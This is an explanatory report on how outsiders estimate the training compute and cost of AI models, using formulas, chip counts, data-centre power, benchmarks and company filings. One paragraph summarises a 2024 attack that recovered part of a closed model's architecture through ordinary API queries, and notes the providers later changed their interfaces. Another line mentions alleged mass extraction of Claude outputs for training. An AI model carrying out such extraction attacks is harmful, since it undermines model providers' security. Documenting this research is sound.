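An Nvidia H100 can do at most about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 of them for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 35% utilisation:

100,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10⁶) = 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

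Readers can judge other claims against this result by scaling it in proportion to the number of chips and days.

Utilisation is often the least reliable number in the calculation. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30 to 50%, but cites about 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model. Few developers publish their utilisation, and one Epoch AI analysis of training trends had estimates for only 22 models. Those estimates showed a slight upward trend.

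The estimate also depends on the number format. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and some developers now do much of their training in 8 bits. Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP whatever the format, so an outsider who wrongly assumes 16 bits could miss up to half of the operations.

Together, the two formulas can supply a missing number. OpenAI stated that its downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. Assuming 35% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, that is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model has 5.1 billion active parameters, so the first formula gives about 86 trillion training tokens, more than five times as many as for Kimi K2. That is possible if repeated tokens are counted, but the true number could be far lower, because the hours may include reinforcement learning and models with so few active parameters often use chips inefficiently.

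### Both methods on the same run

Olmo 3 is one of the few models whose developers published enough information to use both methods. Its main run trained 32 billion parameters, all of them active, on 5.5 trillion tokens, so the first method gives 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The run took about 40,700 chip-days on H100s. At the reported utilisation of 41%, the second method gives 1.43 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 35% more than the first method gives.

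Most of the gap comes from time lost to crashes, restarts and other problems. The second method treats the chips as if they had run at full pace throughout, and at that pace they would have processed 25% more tokens.

The remaining 8% is probably the arithmetic for attention, which the six-FLOP rule leaves out. Each chip processed 1,960 tokens per second, which is 38% of its peak speed by that rule. The team reports 41%, presumably because it counts attention.

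Outsiders may learn how many days a run took from start to finish, but they seldom learn how much of that time was productive. Dividing the first estimate of Olmo's computation by what its chips could have done at peak over the whole period gives an overall utilisation of 30%. When only the start and end dates of a frontier run are known, about 30% may be a better guess than the 40% or more that engineers report for a cluster running smoothly.

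### Clues from a closed model

Companies with closed models usually publish neither parameters nor tokens, so outsiders look for clues in the product.

One clue to a model's size is how fast it answers. To generate a token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory. A server with eight H100s can read about 27 trillion bytes per second. If it sends a user 100 tokens per second, it can read at most 270 billion bytes per token, so the model has at most 270 billion active parameters at one byte each. But the company could be using more chips, faster chips or fewer bytes per parameter. It could also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass, which makes the large model look smaller than it is.

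Prices also give a hint of a model's size. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, which was 15 and 10 times its prices for GPT-4o. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, thinks the price probably reflects the model's size. That is plausible for two models from one company, but GPT-4.5 was not necessarily 10 or 15 times larger, because prices also depend on profit margin, demand and how many users can share a chip.

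For a while, outsiders could find one exact detail of a closed model's architecture, its width, by sending it ordinary queries. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes the method. A model's last layer turns an internal list of a few thousand numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. The width is the length of that list, and the scores can vary in only that many independent ways. The team found the width by collecting enough scores to count those ways. For under $20, they recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it.

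An ordinary model without experts has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters. For GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, this formula gives 174 billion, close to the published 175 billion. But the attack didn't reveal the number of layers, and the formula doesn't work for mixture-of-experts models. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of the attack, so the attack is now mostly of historical interest.

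Speed, price and width are clues to a model's size, but not to how many tokens the developer trained it on. Even an outsider who knew the exact size would therefore have only one of the two inputs to the first formula.

Outsiders can estimate a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores, because better scores tend to go with more compute. Epoch AI collects scores for models whose compute it knows and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. It then uses each curve to find the compute that matches the closed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks.

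When Epoch AI tested this method by holding back models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, while one for the largest Llama 3 model was about a third too low. The method in effect estimates the compute a typical developer would have needed to reach the same scores, so it overestimates the compute of efficient developers and underestimates that of wasteful ones. Training methods also keep improving, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the compute of new ones.

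The method has a bigger problem with reasoning models, which now include most flagship models. Developers train them with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. This can raise scores a lot for relatively little training compute, so Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to them. It said only that OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

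### Epoch AI's estimates for closed models

The table shows some of the figures that Epoch AI published in 2025.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Reported hardware and length of run |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, training time and company statements |

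The GPT-4 estimate is the easiest to check. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At their peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, these chips could have done 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days, so Epoch AI's figure implies a utilisation of about 33%. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on second-hand reports, and Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate.

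The Claude Opus 4 figure is based on much less evidence. Epoch AI started from its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assumed that Anthropic had scaled up from there, and reasoned that a larger model would have taken more compute, which gave a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate doesn't use a count of chips or tokens, so outsiders have little to check it against.

### Grok 4

xAI has said more about its hardware than most of its competitors. Epoch AI took what it knew about the training of Grok 3, made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up, and estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. It warned that xAI's statements are often vague and that the figure is very uncertain. In a summary of its main findings, Epoch AI gives Grok 4's compute as about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and calls it the largest known training run.

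These two numbers are hard to reconcile. At peak 16-bit speed, 246 million H100-hours would produce 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so reaching 5 × 10²⁶ would take 57% utilisation. Typical utilisation of 30 to 50% would give 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶. Any hours xAI spent on reinforcement learning probably widen the gap, because chips generate text at low utilisation and so perform fewer operations per hour than in pretraining. Training partly in 8 bits could close the gap, and so could an error in the number of hours. Other people's claims vary even more. Transformer reports suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but calls them dubious because other estimates are closer to 10²⁶.

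"A few times 10²⁶" is about as precise an estimate as the evidence supports. Subtracting the Grok 3 figure from the Grok 4 one can't reliably show how much compute the additional training took, because the uncertainty in each is far larger than the difference. Epoch AI's figure of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity for Grok 4 can't be used as a check, because Epoch AI calculated it from the same chip-hours.

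### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two estimates for GPT-4.5 use different kinds of evidence. The benchmark method gave 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The other estimate, from Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending, is based on the hardware. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024.

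At 35% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends give 4.9 × 10²⁶. The true value is unlikely to be near either extreme, because the number of chips and the number of days would both have to be unusually low or unusually high. Even the low end is well above the benchmark estimate, probably because GPT-4.5 scored worse than a model with that much training should have. It disappointed many people, and Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. The benchmark method estimates computation from scores, so its figure is too low when a model underperforms, and the hardware estimate is the better one here.

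Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives no figure for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, but argues that it very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5. That would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, an estimate Epoch AI based on limited data. OpenAI had not yet worked out how to apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, which would have taken more experiments and more training tasks. It was also under pressure to release something soon because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, so it focused on post-training a smaller model.

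This explains why OpenAI would have wanted a smaller run, and Epoch AI's other figures allow a rough check of whether the run was smaller. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumed that turning it into a reasoning model added between 1 and 30%. If GPT-5 started from a base model of similar size, the top of both ranges would give 6.5 × 10²⁵, still below the 1.1 × 10²⁶ at the low end of the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI trained a much larger base model for GPT-5 or used far more reinforcement learning, but the conclusion that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 looks fairly safe. It applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, once its experiments are included.

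Epoch AI also asks whether a smaller model's total should include the compute a larger model used to generate its training text. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter. If GPT-OSS-120B had generated all 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's synthetic tokens, that would have taken about 10²³ FLOP, or 5% of the flagship's pretraining compute. With Qwen3-32B, the share would have been about 30%. Including the compute used to train the generating models could multiply the total.

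The article predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. According to a news report, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, which allows a guess at the compute used. If these were Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each could do about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 of them would do 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days and 1.4 × 10²⁷ in 180 days. Training in 8 bits could raise these totals by up to a factor of two. The prediction was therefore probably right, but the range is too wide to tell whether Astra used more than 10²⁷ FLOP.

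### What buildings and chips can show

When a company publishes nothing, outsiders can still use physical evidence to put an upper limit on the size of a training run. Satellite images show the construction and cooling equipment of large data centres. Since chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, the cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use. Permits can give the power supply directly. Epoch AI uses these sources to track the power capacity and construction of large AI data centres.

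Estimating the number of chips from a data center's power requires assumptions about overhead. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI adds 82% for the rest of the server and then 8% for cooling and other losses, which makes about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or 730,000 chips per gigawatt. For Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed higher overheads, which would give about 590,000 chips per gigawatt.

Newer chips do more computation with the same power, so researchers count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1.1 gigawatts of power and about 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is 640,000 per gigawatt, compared with about 920,000 per gigawatt in its estimate for all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025. Someone who estimates a site's computing capacity from its power alone could therefore easily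 be off by 40%.

Chip sales limit the computing power available worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at around 20 million H100-equivalents. Because chips take time to install, only about 16 million were running if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six. Counting chips without considering their speed can mislead. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

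The number of chips a company uses helps in estimating how much computation it could put into a training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this number for five developers, based on their disclosures about power, financial filings, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own work on data centres. The last column below shows how much computation each company could do in 90 days if it used all its chips for one run at 35% utilisation.

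| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Ceiling for a 90-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 4.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |

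No company would come near its ceiling with a 90-day run, because doing so would require shutting down its products. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and much of the rest for experiments. Epoch AI expects training runs to last at most about nine months, and a run of that length would roughly triple these figures.

Ceilings are most useful for testing claims. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. A GPT-4.5 cluster of 100,000 in the middle of 2024 would have been perhaps half of its total, so the top of that range is possible but unlikely. The estimate for Grok 4 is well within xAI's ceiling. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) put xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis at roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s, plus about 30,000 newer chips. In 51 days, the older chips alone could have supplied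 the 246 million chip-hours estimated for Grok 4. This doesn't confirm the estimate, because a run twice as large would also have been possible.

Outsiders can also use these ceilings to compare countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's newer site. At the same utilisation, a training run using all of Horinger would take about 14 times as long as one using all of Colossus 2 to do the same amount of computation. According to Epoch AI posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, no site is likely to be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027.

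### What a building's capacity doesn't reveal

A data centre's owner is often not the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from its competitor xAI. Satellite images from before and after that deal could look the same. Anyone who assumed xAI was still using the building would have overestimated xAI's compute and underestimated Anthropic's.

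A company can use the same servers to train a model, run hundreds of small experiments or answer customers' questions, and can switch between these from one day to the next, so knowing a data center's tenant doesn't reveal what the chips are doing. Epoch AI notes that a million H100-equivalents could handle dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, and its estimates of chip use don't separate training from other uses. The size of a data center therefore gives an upper limit on a run, and only a developer's statement or a leak can show how much of that capacity the run used.

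Even the upper limit fails if a developer trains one model across several sites. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said in a discussion quoted by Lockwood that the company had to use several clusters for GPT-4.5 because it needed more compute than one could provide. If some of those clusters were outside Goodyear, an estimate based on images of Goodyear could be too low. Ontiveros and colleagues single out Google as especially good at this kind of training, so the size of Google's largest site is a poor guide to the size of its largest run.

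Training across several sites will probably become more common as runs get larger. Josh You estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. At 35% utilisation, that many H100s would need about five and a half months. Few companies have had so many chips free in one place. To set a limit on the computation in a multi-site run, an outsider has to add up the capacity of all the sites with fast enough links between them, then decide which took part. Utilisation is also harder to guess, because data takes longer to travel between sites. Transformer describes such training as less efficient.

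### Checking an estimate

Most errors in published estimates come from a few mistakes, which are easy to check for.

| Mistake | Example | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Using total instead of active parameters | Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token | About 31 times too high |
| Using the "sparse" peak speed, which chip makers advertise for calculations that skip some of the numbers and which doesn't apply to ordinary training | 1,979 trillion operations per second for an H100 instead of 989 trillion | Twice too high |
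| Assuming the wrong number format | Treating an 8-bit run as a 16-bit one | Up to half too low |
| Using the utilisation of a smoothly running cluster for the whole calendar period | Olmo 3, at 41% instead of 30% | 35% too high |
| Leaving out reinforcement learning | A reasoning model built on GPT-4o, on Epoch AI's assumptions | 1 to 23% too low, and probably more for later models |
| Counting a base model twice | Adding up the totals for GPT-4o and a reasoning model built on it, when Epoch AI's totals already include the base model | The sum contains GPT-4o's pretraining twice |
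| Counting each document once | A developer that repeats its best data four times | Too low by however much it repeated |
| Crediting a whole site to one run | Colossus 1, which has had two users | No fixed limit; the result is only a ceiling |

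## Estimating what training costs and how much of it is pretraining

Estimating the cost of a training run from its estimated compute also requires the utilisation and the hourly price of a chip. The result is roughly the cost of renting the chips for the final training run, the one that produces a released model. Most publicly quoted training costs are figures of this kind. They leave out most of what the developer spent, so they only weakly support the common claim that pretraining is the most expensive stage.

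### From FLOP to dollars

The calculation has two steps:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 35% utilisation and $2 an hour:

10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600) = 80 million chip-hours

80 million × $2 = $160 million

A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish this run in 33 days.

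Both assumptions could be wrong. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35% utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3.00. Across those ranges, the same run would cost between $120 million and $560 million. Denain and Wu treat each range as the middle 80% of the likely values, and utilisation and price are unlikely to both be at the expensive end. If they vary independently, the middle 80% for the cost is about $150 million to $450 million, which puts the $160 million figure near the low end. Their utilisation range is low because they were pricing runs on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower memory and links.

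If a developer or analyst has given the chip-hours, only the second step is needed. The table applies that step to some of the runs discussed earlier.

| Run | Chip-hours | Rental at $2 | Rental at $1.50 to $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main run | 0.98 million | $2.0 million | $1.5–2.9 million |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.1 million | $4.2 million | $3.2–6.3 million |
| GPT-4.5, from Epoch AI's ranges for chips and days | 86–396 million | $170–790 million | $130 million–1.2 billion |
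| Grok 4, from Epoch AI's estimate | 246 million | $490 million | $370–740 million |

Estimating the cost from FLOP is riskier because the utilisation figure also has to account for lost time. For Olmo 3, using the engineers' figure of 41% would make the estimate about a quarter too low.

A training run can cost less on chips with a higher hourly price. A chip that costs twice as much per hour but does 2.5 times as much arithmetic in that hour cuts the cost by a fifth, if the developer can keep it equally busy.

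### What the rental price leaves out

The rental price covers the chip, the building, the electricity and the cloud company's margin. Suppose a developer buys its chips instead, and each one, with its share of the server and the network, costs $40,000 and lasts four years. Spread over every hour of the four years, that is $1.14 an hour. But the developer has to spend $4 billion on a cluster of 100,000 chips before it can start the training run that would cost $160 million on rented chips. Someone could honestly give either number as the cost of the model, though the $4 billion also pays for everything else the cluster does in four years.

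Electricity adds little to the cost of training. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip and an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it adds 11 cents to each chip-hour. The 310 gigawatt-hours that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4 would cost about $25 million at that price, roughly a twentieth of the cost of renting the chips.

The rental price excludes salaries and the cost of data. Data costs include licences, pay for people who write and grade answers, and sometimes lawyers' fees. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in its copyright settlement, about three times the estimated rental price for training Grok 4.

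Failed runs are harder to account for. When a run crashes and resumes, the lost chip-hours are part of that run's cost, and a good log will include them. But no model's training cost includes abandoned runs, finished models that the developer decides not to release, or the small experiments used to choose the training recipe, though the developer still paid for them.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

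The best-known case of people mistaking a rental price for the whole cost is DeepSeek-V3, a downloadable model released in December 2024. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that training took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

The figure is plausible. The model has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the six-FLOP rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek attributed 2.664 million of the GPU-hours to pretraining, which implies a utilisation of about 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak. This is well within the normal range, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits.

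DeepSeek also stated beside the figure that it excluded earlier research and experiments, but few people repeated that caveat. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and its app went to the top of the download charts. Many commentators then compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. That comparison set the rent for one training run against whole companies' spending on buildings and chips. The fair comparison was with the rent for one American run, which would still have made V3 look cheap, but by a much smaller factor.

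DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in less than two months. At the $40,000 per chip assumed above, buying them would have cost about $82 million, or fifteen times the rental figure.

In September 2025 DeepSeek said that training R1 had cost about $294,000. This covered only the training that turned V3 into R1, but some headlines repeated the earlier misreading and presented it as the price of building a reasoning model.

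### Final runs as a share of research spending

DeepSeek has never published the cost of the excluded research, and few companies publish such figures. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on research compute when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu used these disclosures to work out how much of that spending went on final training runs.

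For each company, they needed the total spending and the cost of the final training runs. The total came from the share documents or, for OpenAI, from an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. To estimate the cost of the final runs, they converted Epoch AI's FLOP estimate for each released model to dollars with the formula above. Because a company pays for a model's development months before its release, they matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. They counted each base model once, even if the company also released a fine-tuned version.

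| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. Because the final runs include post-training, the share for pretraining alone was even lower.

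These percentages look more precise than they are. The totals for the two Chinese companies are disclosed amounts, but the cost of the final runs depends on assumptions about utilisation and price. If the true utilisation was 35% rather than 15%, the final runs cost less than half as much, and their share of the total is smaller too. Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different values to see how much the results changed. In each simulation they applied the same utilisation and price to every model, so errors couldn't cancel out between models.

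MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. The company didn't publish enough to determine the model's training compute, so the estimated cost has a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because the calculation excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the research behind them in the total. Z.ai's share of 12.3% is probably too high, because its disclosed total covers only fees to outside providers and omits any research on its own hardware.

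The study assumes a utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning (RL) in its main text but 1 to 10% in its appendix, so this assumption isn't safe to quote. Each operation would cost five times as much at 1% utilisation as at 5%. This hardly matters for a model with a short RL stage, but it could change the result for one with a long stage.

A share of spending is also different from a share of FLOP. Chips do less useful arithmetic during research, because they sit idle between experiments and while engineers look for bugs. Suppose a company spends 10% of its research money on final runs at 30% utilisation and the other 90% on work at 15%. The final runs would then account for 18% of the FLOP, nearly twice their share of the spending.

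Denain and Wu also looked for signs that companies trailing the frontier get more out of their research money. A company that can copy what already works should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of its spending. MiniMax's share fits this pattern. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, which would be one way to skip experiments. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and such wide error bars, the comparison is inconclusive.

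The main result, that final runs take less than half of research spending, is much safer. For them to have taken half of OpenAI's in 2024, Epoch AI's estimate would have to be too low by a factor of five. For MiniMax, which has the highest share of the three companies, the factor is more than two. But OpenAI's figure is only an outside estimate, the other two companies are small, and none of the figures covers 2026.

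If DeepSeek's spending was in line with these shares, its research compute would have cost four to ten times as much as its final runs, or about $25 million to $58 million for V3 alone. This is a guess based on other companies, but it is more useful than the $5.6 million figure for estimating what it takes to build such a model from scratch.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning within the final run

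Pretraining used to take almost all the compute in a model's final training run. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took about 5,000 of its 2.8 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. When OpenAI built its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, RL was still a small fraction of total training cost, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

Post-training's share has grown since. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training its V3.2 model had cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. Olmo 3 is the easiest case to check. Its pretraining, including mid-training, took about 43,000 chip-days, and the longer RL run that produced its later version took 4,700, or 11% as much. Earlier post-training took nine days. Even if it used all 1,024 chips, post-training would account for only about a quarter of the total chip-days.

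xAI went further, at least by its own account. It said that it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, as The Information reported after the launch in July 2025. A multiple of an unknown amount doesn't reveal much. If Grok 3's RL had taken 1% as much compute as its pretraining, ten times that would still be only a tenth. A chart in xAI's launch presentation showed the two stages of Grok 4 at about the same size, but without numbers on the axis. It suggests that RL had caught up with pretraining at one company, and it falls well short of a measurement.

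The clearest statements that RL has overtaken pretraining in compute come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In February 2026 the company said that post-training its Composer 1.5 model had used more compute than pretraining the base model. For Composer 2, released a month later, a Cursor employee said that only about a quarter of the compute had gone into the base, a version of Moonshot AI's Kimi. Cursor didn't pretrain that base itself, so all its spending on the model went to later training.

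Cursor is an unusual case, though. It builds models for coding, which suits RL well because software can check whether code works. It also started from a base that took relatively little compute to pretrain. The original Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is much easier to exceed with RL than a pretraining run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Cursor's models therefore show that post-training can account for most of the compute in a final run, but not whether it does for general models at the frontier.

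RL's share of training also depends on whether a company counts FLOP or money, because chips run at lower utilisation in RL than in pretraining. Suppose pretraining runs at 30% utilisation and RL at 10%, which is within both of Denain and Wu's ranges. Each operation in RL then costs three times as much as one in pretraining. RL would match the cost of pretraining with a third of the FLOP, and with equal FLOP it would account for three quarters of the two stages' combined cost. If xAI's chart showed FLOP, RL may already have been the more expensive stage of Grok 4.

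### The cost of serving users

A developer pays for a pretraining run once, while the cost of answering users grows with every question. How the two costs compare depends on how popular the model is, how long it stays in service, and on efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, although users tend to spend some of the saving on harder tasks.

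The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which published its accounts in October 2026 to sell shares. The table shows the breakdown from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic reported the total and the cost of serving customers, and Tom's Hardware estimated the figures in the last two rows.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
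| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Serving took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute in 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, although revenue had grown fourteenfold. This doesn't establish that most of the money goes to training, because the last row combines final runs with experiments, synthetic data and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic doesn't break that row down, and describes its compute as one shared pool.

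Pretraining would have had to take at least 40% of everything in the last row to cost more than the $2.38 billion spent on serving customers. The highest share in Denain and Wu's study was 22.6%, and that included post-training. At the study's three shares, Anthropic's final runs would have cost about $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion in the half-year. Anthropic's share could differ from those companies' shares, but it would have to be much higher for pretraining to cost more than serving. Anthropic was also short of chips and turned demand away, so with more capacity it would probably have spent more on serving.

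OpenAI's figures are less reliable. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That puts 2025 at about $17 billion. Leaked accounts cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, put OpenAI's total costs for 2025 at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. This roughly matches the $17 billion, though payments to Microsoft aren't the same as compute spending. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the compute went to serving customers, which would be roughly $8 billion, many times the rent for any known training run.

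OpenAI's and Anthropic's serving costs aren't directly comparable, because the companies have accounted differently for sales of their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts all of that revenue as its own and pays for the chips. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only a fifth of the revenue and didn't pay for the chips, so its accounts for those years leave out part of the cost of serving its models.

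### The latest company figures

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, against threefold at OpenAI. The filing supports the quarterly figure. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months, and subtracting the first half leaves $9.9 billion. That is up from $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

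Anthropic's compute bill may have grown faster than its computing power. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about $5 billion of the $9.9 billion third-quarter total was for compute booked at short notice, which the company says costs significantly more than its long-term contracts. If the short-term compute cost, say, 50% more, the same computing power would have cost $8.2 billion under long-term contracts. An outsider who divided the full $9.9 billion by a long-term price would then overestimate Anthropic's chip-hours by about a fifth.

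*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's operating expenses for the quarter at $17.5 billion. A little over half of that was for compute. The rest included salaries, fees to sales partners and $2 billion for a donation programme. So even a complete account of Anthropic's compute would leave out nearly half of its spending.

Anthropic has also signed contracts worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Headlines about the cost of AI often cite commitments of this size, which stretch over many years and cover serving models as well as training them. The roughly $70 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 is a better guide to near-term spending, but it doesn't indicate the size of the next pretraining run.

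Share-offering documents are better evidence than leaks because a company is legally answerable for them. Leaked projections can also go out of date quickly. *Race to a Trillion*, an April 2026 newsletter article by aicentral based on investor documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal, put the cost of running the models at more than half of revenue at both companies. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, put it at about 15% for the first half of the year. However, the filing's 2026 figures are unaudited, and it is a preliminary prospectus that the company may still change.

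### The version of the claim that survives

Pretraining was the most expensive part of the final training run for nearly every large model up to about 2024, and it probably still is for many. Cursor's models are exceptions, and nobody outside the companies can be sure about the newest reasoning models. The available evidence indicates that pretraining is not the largest part of everything a company spends on developing models, or of its whole compute bill.

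Pretraining might still be the largest use of research compute if it is defined to include more than final runs. Many of the experiments that precede a final run are themselves small pretraining runs, like the hundred or so models that the K2 Team trained to choose its data mix. Companies also pretrain large models that they never release. Counting all of these as pretraining would raise its share well above the 10 to 20% or so that final runs take. Outsiders can't check how far, because companies have so far published only totals, without saying what their experiments were for.

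## Finding out what data a model was trained on

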